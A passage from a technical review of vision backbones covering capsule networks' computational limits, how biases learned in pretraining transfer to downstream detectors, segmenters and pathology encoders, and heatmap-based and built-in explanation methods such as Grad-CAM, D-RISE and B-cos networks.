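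Another obstacle is the memory and computation that routing requires. The original routing layer needs 1,152 × 10 × 8 × 16 weights, or about 1.5 million, for ten classes and images 28 pixels wide. With 1,000 classes, that layer would need 147 million, nearly six times as many as a whole ResNet-50, even before allowing for larger images. Mitterreiter and colleagues also compared routing with attention. For n vectors of length d, the time for routing grows as n²d², compared with n²d + nd² for attention. With 1,000 vectors of length 16, routing takes about 16 times as much work. *ProtoCaps* (2023) avoids repeated rounds of routing, but its test on ImageNet photographs at the usual 224 by 224 pixels still used only ten dog breeds.

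### Detection and segmentation

Capsules have worked in larger vision systems, though not as reusable backbones. In *Deformable Capsules for Object Detection*, LaLonde, Khosravan and Bagci (2021) calculated that giving every COCO class its own capsule at each position would take 86 gigabytes of memory to store a single layer's votes, far more than a graphics card of the time could hold. They instead used two capsules per position, one for the object's appearance and the other for its class.

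*Deformable Capsules for Object Detection* reports results on COCO on a par with those of comparable convolutional detectors, with fewer false detections. Its capsules are in the head, and the features come from an ordinary convolutional backbone, DLA-34. The result shows that a capsule head can use convolutional features, but it doesn't test whether a capsule backbone would suit other heads.

SegCaps comes closer, because it uses capsules both to encode the image and to produce the pixel labels. *Capsules for Object Segmentation* (LaLonde, 2018) applied it to lung scans of 512 by 512 pixels. Each higher capsule receives votes only from a small neighbourhood, which keeps the computation manageable. "Deconvolutional" capsules then enlarge the coarse maps to full size. SegCaps was more accurate than U-Net, a standard medical segmenter, with 95.4% fewer weights. However, efficiency on a specialised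 task is little evidence of transfer, since LaLonde designed SegCaps as a complete segmenter and did not move its encoder to another task.

### The missing transfer experiment

Recent work has pursued other questions. *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) proves that the routing procedure converges, but not that it converges to a useful answer. *FastCaps* (2025) prunes capsule networks and simplifies their routing to make them run faster on programmable chips. *Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data* (2026) combines many capsule networks into one classifier, using capsules because they work well on small datasets. A backbone usually has nearly the opposite role, learning from a large dataset to help with tasks that have little data.

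Neither these studies nor the experiments in Gu's thesis pretrain a capsule network on a large dataset, reuse it for detection or segmentation, and compare it with a convolutional backbone. There is therefore no direct evidence of how well capsule features transfer.

The indirect evidence is discouraging. Kornblith and colleagues found that less accurate ImageNet classifiers usually make worse backbones, and capsule networks are far less accurate than a ResNet-50. But that finding comes from convolutional networks, and robust backbones are a partial exception to it. Dead capsules are a more specific concern, because their outputs are always near zero and give a new head nothing to use. Mitterreiter and colleagues found them in networks trained on small images with the original kind of routing, so newer designs may not have them.

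A fair test would freeze a capsule network and a convolutional network of equal size and similar ImageNet accuracy, train the same heads on both, and compare them on clean, corrupted and attacked images. The attacks would have to target the capsules' votes as well as the final output, because attacking only the output could make the capsule backbone look more robust than it is, as it once did for capsule classifiers.

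## Biases learned from pretraining data

Convolution, attention and capsules each build some preferences into a backbone, and it learns others from its pretraining images. Training strengthens the backbone's reliance on any cue that helps predict the labels, whether or not a person would use it. If the dogs in the training photographs usually appear with people, the backbone learns to treat a person as evidence for "dog".

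### How a cue outlasts fine-tuning

A hypothetical classifier with two inputs shows when such a cue survives. It scores an image as a·x₁ + b·x₂ and labels it "dog" if the score is positive and "cat" if negative. x₁ describes the animal (1 for a typical dog, −1 for a typical cat), and x₂ is the number of people in the image. Pretraining on images in which people appear only with dogs has set a to 1 and b to 2.

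Fine-tuning then adjusts a and b, but it cannot change the weight of an input that is always 0, as in Kumar and colleagues' account of feature distortion. What happens to b therefore depends on the downstream images.

- If they show no people, b stays at 2. Suppose that a rises to 3. A cat with two people then scores −3 + 4 = 1, and the model answers "dog".
- If people appear equally often with cats and dogs, training drives b towards 0.
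- If people appear mostly with dogs, b settles at a positive value, even if pretraining had left it at 0.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, used the first case to explain how a bias can reach a downstream model. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, proved a general result that covers all three. If a linear classifier's logistic loss has a minimum, gradient descent ends at

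ŵ = w\* + the part of the initial weights at right angles to every downstream image

where w\* depends only on the downstream data. Pretraining can therefore change the classifier's answers only on inputs that vary in ways the downstream images do not. Deep networks don't obey this rule exactly, but it predicts much of what the experiments found.

A frozen backbone passes on cues differently, through its features. If a person in an image makes those features more like the ones the backbone produces for dogs, any head that uses them will also respond to people, even though the head is trained from scratch and inherits no weight for people.

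### Texture and shape

The best-known learned preference is for texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) used style transfer, which repaints one image with the textures of another, to make 1,280 pictures with conflicting cues. A ResNet-50 classified one of them, a cat shape with elephant skin, as an Indian elephant. Shape bias is the percentage of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and between 17.2% and 42.9% for three older convolutional networks.

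ImageNet makes this preference for texture easy to learn. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. On these images, the patch network's top five predictions included the right class only 10.0% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%, and since the architecture was the same, the change came from the data.

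They also used the retrained networks as backbones for a Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC.

| Backbone's training images | ImageNet accuracy | Detection AP50 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 70.7 |
| Stylised ImageNet | 60.2% | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7% | 75.1 |

Geirhos and colleagues attribute the 4.4-point gain to shape, which matters for drawing boxes. The backbone trained only on stylised images (second row) complicates this explanation, because it only matched the standard backbone in detection. However, it was 16 points worse at classifying ImageNet, so its features were better for detection than its accuracy would suggest. The two best backbones were also trained on more varied images and for much longer, and either difference could account for part of the gain.

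*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the test because the repainting puts texture on the background as well as the object, and the texture often contains pieces of shape. The human participants also chose their answers from icons showing silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs. They removed texture with a smoothing filter, and shape by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the squares. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% when a coarse grid destroyed the overall shape, but only 28% when a finer grid destroyed local shapes too. With the finer grid, people kept 76%, a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%, and ConvNeXtV2 kept 65%.

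These numbers show how strongly the older network depended on local shape, but they are not a fair ranking of the cues because the methods removed different amounts of each signal. The researchers found that a nearly identical filter left about half of the texture signal, while the fine grid left less than a fifth of the shape signal.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often disagreed about which texture a cue-conflict picture showed. They also object that shape bias is a ratio, so a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Their replacement test has 6,000 images that present shape or texture on its own. It scores each cue by the average of 1/r, where r is the correct class's rank among all the model's guesses. ResNet-50's texture preference fell from 0.77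 on the old test to 0.49, or almost no preference, on the new one.

Recent backbones tend to favour shape. All the versions of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) that Kim and colleagues tested had a statistically significant preference for shape on the new benchmark. On the old benchmark, only one of the three OpenCLIP models had a significant preference. The significance tests don't measure how strong these preferences are.

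Adversarially trained ResNet-50s showed a large increase in shape bias on the old test. On the new benchmark, 12 such networks showed no significant change in preference and did not use either cue more. Greater reliance on shape is therefore unlikely to explain the accuracy gains that robust backbones bring on some tasks.

There is stronger evidence that training data determines which cues a network uses than that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture, a claim that has not held up well. This evidence extends beyond ImageNet. Burgert and colleagues found that models for medical images relied more on colour, and models for satellite images more on texture.

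### A yellow square on the dogs

Salman and colleagues deliberately introduced a bias in pretraining so they could follow it to downstream tasks. They added a small yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs, without changing the labels, and pretrained a ResNet-18 on the modified dataset. They then reused the model for other classification tasks whose training images contained no squares.

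At test time they added the square to the downstream images and counted how often a correct answer became wrong. Because a square might confuse any model, they ran the same test on models whose backbone was pretrained on unmodified ImageNet. These models made fewer errors, and the difference in error counts measures the inherited bias.

With a frozen backbone, the bias transferred to every downstream task tested. Full fine-tuning weakened it but did not remove it. In a CIFAR-10 test with full fine-tuning, the square affected the other architectures less than ResNet-18, so the main results may overstate how much bias a fully fine-tuned model usually inherits. Adding the square to more of the dog images made the original classifier more sensitive to it, but the downstream models' sensitivity showed no clear trend. Developers therefore cannot judge the risk from how common a cue was in the pretraining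 data.

Adding squares at random to the downstream training images, so that the square predicted nothing, removed the bias after full fine-tuning but only reduced it with a frozen backbone. Some bias probably remained because the square changes features that the head also needs for recognising objects, so the head cannot ignore the square without losing useful information.

More natural cues had a similar effect. In one experiment, Salman and colleagues pretrained a model on COCO images in which dogs, but not cats, appeared with people, then fine-tuned it on images of cats and dogs without people. People in an image still pushed the model toward predicting "dog", even after full fine-tuning, as the two-input example predicts.

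In another experiment, they pretrained a model to tell old faces from young ones in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. Four-fifths of the old faces were men and four-fifths of the young ones were women. After fine-tuning on women only, half of them old and half young, the model was still more likely to call men old.

With a frozen backbone, adding men to the downstream data did not remove this bias either. How serious this failure is depends on the proportion of men in that data, which the paper leaves unclear. According to the main text, there were equal numbers of men and women, but according to the appendix, the plotted results come from a set that was 80% women.

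Standard ImageNet weights pass on unintended biases. ImageNet classifiers tend to predict "tennis ball" when an image contains a yellow circle and "chain-link fence" when it contains a chain pattern. Salman and colleagues overlaid these patterns on test images from CIFAR-10, which has neither class. The predictions of models built on ImageNet weights shifted heavily towards particular classes, whether or not the backbone had been frozen. Models trained on CIFAR-10 from random weights were not affected. The experiment shows that the sensitivity exists, but not how often it causes errors on ordinary photographs.

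### Overwriting a bias with downstream data

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic. They trained a ResNet-50 to classify the gender of CelebA faces, which gave it features closely tied to gender. They then fine-tuned all its layers to detect 11 other attributes, using 1,024 images for each. Their controls were backbones pretrained to detect hats, fringes or chubby faces. They measured bias as the gap between women and men in the false positive rate, which is the share of faces without an attribute that the model wrongly labels as having it.

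The gendered backbone produced more bias than the controls for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes, but not for the other seven attributes. Inheritance was stronger when the attribute correlated closely with gender in the downstream data and when it was harder to see than gender. Inheritance weakened with more data, and the gendered and control backbones became equally biased at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags.

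Wang and Russakovsky then changed the composition of the downstream training set. The next table shows results for a backbone pretrained without labels using MoCo. In the test data, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags. A higher AUROC means better detection, and a negative gap means more false positives for men.

| Women among training faces with eye bags | AUROC, new images | Gap, new images | AUROC, reweighted | Gap, reweighted |
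|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.89 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.89 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

Selecting different images removed almost half of the gap without lowering AUROC. Removing nearly all of it lowered AUROC by 0.03. Giving more weight to some of the existing images, which requires no new data, was about half as effective at first.

The same approach helped with objects that look different around the world. Wang and Russakovsky tested household objects from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes at many income levels. They fine-tuned on only 128 images, 10% from Dollar Street and the rest from COCO. With an ImageNet backbone, the correct object was among the top five predictions 8.4% of the time, compared with 13.1% for a backbone pretrained on a more geographically diverse dataset. Raising the Dollar Street share to 20%, or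 about 13 more images, increased the ImageNet backbone's accuracy to 21.7%. Accuracy was low throughout, but a few well-chosen downstream images raised it more than the more diverse pretraining set did.

Wang and Russakovsky attribute the difference between their results and those of Salman and colleagues to the frozen layers. That explanation fits the yellow square case, where random squares in the downstream data neutralised the bias only when the whole network could change. It does not explain the case of dogs and people, where the bias survived full fine-tuning because the downstream images contained no people and so could not correct the model's use of that cue. Overwriting a bias seems to require both a trainable backbone and downstream images in which the cue appears without predicting the label. The developer also has to know which cue to look for.

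### What pretraining cannot fix

In the third case of the two-input example, the downstream data created the bias, and no starting weights could prevent it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether this holds for deep networks. They measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on shifted images exceeds that expected of a model trained from scratch with the same ordinary accuracy. If models trained from scratch with 80% ordinary accuracy usually score 60% on the shifted images, a pretrained model that also has 80% ordinary accuracy but scores 65% on the shifted images has an effective robustness of 5 points.

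In one experiment, the ImageNet training images were tinted so that the tint partly predicted the class, but this link was removed in the test images. Pretrained vision transformers had almost no effective robustness, because they learned the misleading cue just as readily as models trained from scratch. In another experiment, only the test images were tinted, and the pretrained models had a clear advantage. Pretraining helped with conditions that were missing from the downstream training data, but not with misleading patterns in that data.

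This limit also held for larger models. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested 55 pretrained models on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set collected to resemble ImageNet. The largest had a billion weights and had learned from two billion image-text pairs, but none of the 55 had an effective robustness above 1.80%. Some had a substantial advantage on sketches of the same classes. ImageNet-V2 does not fit the rule perfectly, since pretraining helped little even on the images that looked least like ImageNet. The researchers suggest that these images may be harder.

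One remedy is to rely on pretraining for breadth and fine-tune on a dataset small enough to clean. In CelebA, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a hair-colour classifier learns to use gender as a cue. A CLIP model fine-tuned on the whole dataset was barely more robust than models trained from scratch. Researchers then took 32 photographs of women and added a copy of each with the hair colour changed. When fine-tuned on these 64 images, the same CLIP model was accurate overall and did far better on its worst-performing group.

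This worked because CLIP's features let the model apply what it had learned about women's hair to men. Salman and colleagues also fine-tuned a face classifier on women only, but their backbone had learned a false link between gender and age, which carried over to the classifier's predictions for men. A model fine-tuned on a small, clean dataset relies on the backbone for everything the dataset leaves out, so it also inherits the backbone's biases.

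### Hospitals and scanners in pathology encoders

Pathology encoders are backbones pretrained on scans of thin, stained slices of tissue. Developers reuse them to detect tumours or predict mutations. The colours and sharpness of a scan depend on the laboratory's stain and scanner, and encoders learn these differences along with the biology. If one hospital contributes most of the examples of a certain cancer, a head can learn to recognise that hospital's scanner instead of the cancer.

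The PathoROB benchmark uses a robustness index to measure whether an encoder's features group tissue by class or by hospital. For each piece of tissue, it finds the pieces with the most similar features, then counts those of the same tissue class from another hospital (S) and those of another class from the same hospital (O). The index is S/(S + O), so 80 neighbours of the first kind and 20 of the second give 0.8. Phikon-v2, a public encoder, had an index of only about 0.02 on lymph-node scans from five Dutch hospitals, so its features grouped the scans almost entirely by hospital.

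Two studies fine-tuned existing encoders to remove this information. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned ten encoders but does not describe the training method. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) fine-tuned seven with a published method, SPECTRA.

SPECTRA uses a dataset called PLISM, which shows the same tissue under 13 stains and seven scanners. It takes a small tile scanned under one combination of stain and scanner, and trains the encoder to pick out the same location among 900 tiles scanned under another. For tile i, the loss in its basic form is

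−log( exp(sᵢᵢ/0.07) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/0.07) )

where sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the features of tile i and those of candidate j. All 900 candidates share one stain and one scanner, so the encoder can find the match only from the tissue. The method needs no diagnostic labels and trains small added matrices that amount to less than 5% of the encoder's weights.

The next table shows the five encoders that both studies covered. The HEST benchmark tests how well encoders predict gene activity from tissue images, and its score is the average correlation between predicted and measured activity.

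| Encoder | Robustness index, before | Filiot and colleagues | SPECTRA | HEST, before | Filiot and colleagues | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.375 | 0.394 | 0.391 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.395 | 0.417 | 0.412 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.414 | 0.429 | 0.424 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.415 | 0.429 | 0.423 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.403 | 0.414 | 0.409 |

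The robustness index rose sharply, and performance on other tasks rose slightly. The 43% performance gain that Filiot and colleagues advertise is based on leaderboard ranks. Across their ten encoders, the average HEST score rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and the average on 63 whole-slide classification and survival prediction tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. SPECTRA raised the average AUROC on 38 slide classification tasks by 0.009 to 0.038, depending on the encoder.

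The averages don't show all the losses. Across SPECTRA's seven encoders and HEST's nine tasks, gene prediction improved in 42 cases and worsened in 21. Average calibration worsened for four of the seven encoders. The most consistent loss was on TCGA-uniform, a 32-class cancer classification test, where scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points.

In TCGA, the archive used in that test, each site code corresponds to a single type of cancer. An encoder that recognises the site could therefore score well without recognising the cancer. The drop in performance may only reflect the removal of that shortcut, or SPECTRA may have removed useful biological information. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

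Both studies also found that the treated encoders lost less accuracy under adversarial attack, although SPECTRA does not train on adversarial examples. In Filiot and colleagues' tests, all ten encoders improved. Virchow2 improved the most, and its average accuracy drop shrank from 31.1 to 7.7 points.

Some of the evidence comes from hospitals and equipment not included in the fine-tuning. Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned Phikon-v2 without data from the five Dutch hospitals. Before fine-tuning, the model's features for scans from those hospitals formed clusters that partly matched the hospitals and had no relation to whether the tissue contained a tumour. Afterwards, the clusters largely matched whether a tumour was present and had almost no relation to the hospital.

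SPECTRA tested its encoders on two scanners and three stains held out from training. Across scanners, the rate at which the encoders found the matching tile among 256 candidates rose from 75–98% before treatment to at least 99% after. Across stains, it rose from 56–83% to 88–93%. But the training data included the same tissue locations under other stains and scanners. SPECTRA also used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, so its PathoROB robustness index is somewhat optimistic.

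Neither study trained a diagnostic model at some hospitals and measured its accuracy at others. Removing the hospital's signature from the features should improve accuracy at new hospitals, but a head fine-tuned on biased local data could still learn a new shortcut.

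## Opacity: what explanations of downstream models inherit

Researchers could measure the hospital's influence on pathology encoders because they knew to look for it. A developer who doesn't know which cue a model relies on needs an explanation of the model's output. The downstream model inherits opacity if that explanation must refer to backbone features that nobody can describe. The steps added by the head also need explaining.

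### One detection traced backwards

Suppose the Faster R-CNN outputs the label "person" for the street photograph, with a confidence of 0.93 and four box coordinates. This output traces back to the pixels as follows.

1. The box survived duplicate removal, which discards a box that overlaps strongly with a more confident one of the same class. A second pedestrian could go unreported because of a neighbour's score.
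2. The class score is a weighted sum of 1,024 values in the head's last hidden layer. Those depend on another 1,024 values, which depend on 12,544 numbers (a 7 by 7 grid with 256 values per position). The coordinates use the same hidden layer with different weights, so "why a person?" and "why here?" need separate answers.
3. The 12,544 numbers come from the neck's map with one position per 8 pixels. The neck built this map from three stages of the backbone, which have 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels.
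4. Each channel responds to some pattern that helped to classify ImageNet. Nobody has labelled these patterns. The only units with names were the classifier's 1,000 outputs, and the developer discarded them along with the final layer.

The trace is much shorter for a linear head on a frozen backbone. Each score is a weighted sum of backbone features, so describing every feature would nearly complete the explanation. In the detector, even describing every backbone feature would leave the first two steps unexplained.

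### Grad-CAM

Attribution methods avoid naming features and instead produce a heatmap of the pixels that mattered. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses gradients. For an output score y and a layer with feature maps Aₖ, it computes

αₖ = average over all positions of ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

heatmap(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

The weight αₖ measures how much the score would rise if feature map k became more active. Suppose one map has a value of 4 on the pedestrian and a weight of 0.5, while another has a value of 6 on the road and a weight of −0.1. The pedestrian's position gets 2, and the road gets 0 because negative results are set to 0. The heatmap is as coarse as the chosen layer, so software enlarges it to cover the image.

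The averaging is a problem in detectors because one box's score depends mainly on a few positions, but αₖ applies to the whole map. In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) found that when they used Grad-CAM to explain a single box from the detector YOLOv3, it highlighted all objects of similar classes.

### D-RISE

Their own method, D-RISE, needs no access to the detector's internals. It extends a random-masking method for classifiers that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced in *RISE*. To explain one detection, D-RISE takes these steps.

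1. It generates about 5,000 random masks. Each starts as a 16 by 16 grid in which every cell has an even chance of being hidden, and is then enlarged, with soft edges and a random shift.
2. It runs the detector on every masked image.
3. It compares each box the detector proposes with the target box. The similarity is the IoU of the two boxes, times the cosine similarity of their class probabilities, times the proposal's "objectness" score if the detector has one.
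4. Each mask's weight is the highest similarity that any proposal reached.
5. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the masks.

If a mask hides the pedestrian's legs, the best proposal may cover only the upper half of the box. With an IoU of 0.5 and a class similarity of 0.9, the mask's weight is 0.45. If a mask hides a parked car instead, the IoU might be 0.95 and the class similarity 0.98, which gives a weight of 0.93. Over thousands of masks, the pixels that the detector relies on get higher totals.

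D-RISE accepts any box as its target, so it can also be used to examine an object the detector missed. In one photograph the detector missed a backpack, yet the heatmap highlighted its straps, which suggests that the model used the right evidence but lost the object at a later step. Other heatmaps extended beyond the box, for instance to the tap above a sink. D-RISE is slow, taking about 70 seconds per image with YOLOv3 and 170 with Faster R-CNN on one graphics processor.

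### Testing whether a heatmap is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it shows what the model used. Petsiuk and colleagues compared D-RISE with Grad-CAM and the plain gradient of the class score, using YOLOv3's detections on COCO.

| Method | Peak inside the box | Peak on the object | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 73.0% | 52.0% | 0.046 | 0.456 |
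| Grad-CAM | 52.3% | 42.1% | 0.076 | 0.405 |
| D-RISE | 96.6% | 84.6% | 0.044 | 0.562 |

The first two columns come from the "pointing game", which checks whether the heatmap's highest point lies on the object. A heatmap scores well if it agrees with people, so a faithful heatmap of a detector that relied on the background would score poorly. Deletion and insertion test the model more directly. Deletion removes pixels in order of importance and measures how quickly the detection deteriorates, while insertion adds them to an empty image.

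D-RISE does only slightly better than the plain gradient on the deletion test. Both tests also favour D-RISE, because they score the detector's output with D-RISE's own similarity measure, while the two methods it is compared with explained only a class probability.

In a better test, researchers plant a known cause. Petsiuk and colleagues put a coloured dot at a corner of every fire hydrant's box in the training images and trained a YOLOv3 on them. When they moved the dot, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant in empty background, and the D-RISE heatmap highlighted the dot. In another image the detector called a hydrant a bottle, and the heatmap highlighted the hydrant's bottle-like top. These are individual examples, and the researchers report no success rate. They also randomised the detector's weights, which made the heatmaps unintelligible, as expected if the heatmaps depend on what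 the model has learned.

D-RISE doesn't require interpreting the backbone's unlabelled features, but it shows only which parts of the image affected the detection. A heatmap on a pedestrian's legs doesn't show whether the detector responded to their shape or to the texture of the trousers. If the detection is wrong, the heatmap also doesn't show whether the backbone or the head caused the error.

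### Contrastive relevance for classifiers

Gu found a similar lack of specificity in classifiers. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from a class score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. On a VGG16 classifier, the heatmaps for different classes were almost identical, even when Gu chose the classes at random. One likely reason is that all the classes share the same backbone features, so most of each class's score follows the same path back to the pixels.

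Gu's contrastive version runs LRP twice, once from the target class and once with the same score spread evenly over all the other classes:

R_contrastive = max(0, R − R_dual)

In a hypothetical image of a zebra and an elephant, a pixel on the zebra's stripes might have a relevance of 0.8 for "zebra" and 0.3 for everything else. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 0.5. A pixel on the elephant might have a relevance of 0.6 for "zebra" and 0.9 for everything else, and because the difference is negative, it is set to 0. The contrastive heatmaps did better than plain LRP in the pointing game and in a test that removes pixels.

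### Why robust models have clearer gradients

The plain gradient of an ordinary classifier usually looks like noise. After adversarial training, it tends to be sparser and to follow the outlines of objects. A short calculation explains the sparsity. If an attacker may change each pixel value by at most a small ε, the most damaging choice is to move every value by ε in the direction of its gradient, so

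max L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

Adversarial training therefore also penalises the sum of the absolute gradients. This penalty shrinks a gradient of 0.01 as strongly as a gradient of 1, so it drives many small gradients to zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) develops the idea into a theory in which adversarial training selects a classifier that balances accuracy, complexity and the average of this sum.

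With an ℓ₂ budget, the sum becomes the ordinary length of the gradient, which does not favour sparsity in the same way. Being sparse and looking meaningful to people are therefore different properties of a gradient, and the second requires separate evidence.

### Gradients in segmenters and detectors

Sandoval-Segura tested segmenters by blanking out a 100-by-100-pixel square of an image and filling it in with projected gradient descent (PGD). The procedure changed the pixels to make the segmenter's output match the correct labels, with a penalty for altering the rest of the image. It did not reward realism, so any plausible filling has to come from the segmenter's gradients.

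An ordinary segmenter filled the squares with fine, noise-like patterns. Adversarially trained segmenters usually produced plausible colours and shapes, and one completed an aircraft's cabin and added a rudder, but they failed on faces and could not produce a matching pair of headlights. The segmenter with a robust backbone and an ordinarily trained classifier did better than the ordinary one but still could not fill the squares plausibly. A backbone thus seems to pass on some of its gradient quality, as it does with robustness, but Sandoval-Segura judged this by eye from a handful of pictures, without any measurements.

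Morshuis and colleagues used their knee-scan detector to generate alternative reconstructions of a scan. They had adversarially fine-tuned the detector's transformer backbone on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which worked better than using knee scans. For each new reconstruction, they moved the detector's features for suspicious regions as far as possible from those of earlier reconstructions, while keeping the scan consistent with the scanner's measurements. A separate Faster R-CNN missed fewer injuries in these reconstructions than in those from repeated sampling, with similar or better average precision, for all three reconstruction methods tested.

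This shows that the robust backbone's gradients led to medically relevant changes, while the original backbone's did not. It does not test whether the robust backbone's gradients explain why the detector reported a particular injury.

### A plausible picture may be unfaithful

People tend to trust a heatmap that outlines the object, even if the model didn't use the object, and they may distrust a noisy heatmap that is accurate. Sandoval-Segura describes an experiment by Ilyas and others, who perturbed images slightly towards a wrong class and relabelled them as that class, so an image that still looked like a horse might be labelled "dog". A network trained on these images still classified ordinary ones well, so the faint patterns must contain real information about the classes. If an ordinary detector relies on such patterns, a faithful explanation of it will look like noise. Adversarial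 training then gives a clearer heatmap by producing a different model, so that heatmap is weak evidence about the original.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised the sparsity of gradient heatmaps from 0.49 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it also raised a measure of how much the heatmap changes relative to the model's outputs from 2.33 to 2.55, where lower is better. Both measures also rose on two other datasets. Even a sparse heatmap is a doubtful guide to the model's scores if it changes when those scores barely do.

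Their remedy blurs the feature maps after the network's first block during adversarial training. This kept most of the sparsity and made the heatmaps more stable relative to the outputs than adversarial training alone, though on CIFAR-10 the score improved only from 2.55 to 2.54. In a study with 65 participants, people found the new heatmaps more trustworthy. That is evidence that the heatmaps are plausible, and the researchers used a separate pixel-removal test to check that they had not become less faithful.

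### B-cos networks

Another approach changes the backbone so that an exact explanation comes with every output. A B-cos network replaces each linear unit, which computes w · x, with

f(x) = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) × ŵ · x

where ŵ is w scaled to length 1 and cos(x, w) measures how closely the input matches the weights. Take B = 2 and an input of length 10. With a cosine of 0.9, the output is 0.9 × 9, or 8.1. With a cosine of 0.2, it is only 0.2 × 2, or 0.4. A unit can respond strongly only if its weights resemble the input, so training pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in images. *B-cos Networks* (2022) found that this alignment increased with B.

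The network has no constant terms, so for any image x its output equals W(x)x, a single matrix applied to the pixels. If the "zebra" score is 12, the pixels' contributions add up to exactly 12. Ordinary ReLU networks can be summarized similarly, but the matrix doesn't account for the part of the score that comes from their constant terms, and it looks like noise.

However, the matrix depends on the image, so removing a pixel that contributed 2 to the score won't necessarily lower the score by 2.

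Early B-cos networks had to be trained from scratch. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) converted pretrained networks into B-cos networks by removing the constant terms, setting B to 2 and fine-tuning. The table shows ImageNet accuracy in percent.

| Network | Original | B-cos from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1 | 75.9 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9 | 75.9 | 77.3 |
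| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 76.3 |
| ViT-S | 74.4 | 69.2 | 75.2 |
| ViT-B | 75.3 | 74.4 | 75.3 |

Converted models reached the accuracy of models trained from scratch about five times faster on average. Most lost little or no accuracy in the conversion, but the newer ResNet-50, the strongest starting model, lost 3.6 points.

To test the explanations, Arya and colleagues arranged images of different classes in a grid and measured how well the heatmap for each class picked out the right image. An ordinary ResNet-18 scored 21.4%, and the converted one scored 87.6%. The converted model scored only 47.2% when its constant terms were left in.

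They also converted a ResNet-50 CLIP image encoder, training it to reproduce the original's features. The converted encoder came closer to the original CLIP's accuracy than an earlier method that maps a B-cos network's features onto CLIP's, both with a new linear head and without any further training. Heatmaps explaining the whole image's match with a text such as "A photo of a cow" were spread over the picture, and became sharp only when the researchers gave more weight to the regions that matched the text best.

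Results on medical images are less favourable. In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025), the built-in heatmaps of three B-cos versions overlapped with the annotated findings by 1.6 to 4.6 mIoU on one dataset, compared with 15.6 for Grad-CAM on an ordinary network. On a measure based on where the heatmap's total weight falls, B-cos scored 13.2 to 16.2 and Grad-CAM 14.1. B-cos heatmaps may overlap less because they consist of fine detail, whereas Grad-CAM's consist of broad patches. Neither measure shows which kind is more faithful.

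The exact summary should still hold after fine-tuning because it follows from the form of the layers, as with Lébé and colleagues' constrained detector. It holds for any weights, as long as nobody adds constant terms back. Experiments would have to test whether the heatmaps stay easy to read. Arya and colleagues tested classification and heatmaps but did not fine-tune a converted backbone inside a detector or segmenter. An ordinary detection head would also break the exact summary because its layers contain constant terms, and region selection and duplicate removal would still need their own explanation.

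### Sparse autoencoders on frozen backbones

A sparse autoencoder leaves the backbone alone and tries to supply the missing labels. It is a small network that rewrites a feature vector x as a much longer list s, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then reconstructs x from that list:

s = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c), x̂ = W_dec s + b

Training minimises the squared reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on non-zero entries. Each entry stands for one direction in the backbone's feature space, and people name the entry by looking at the images that activate it most.

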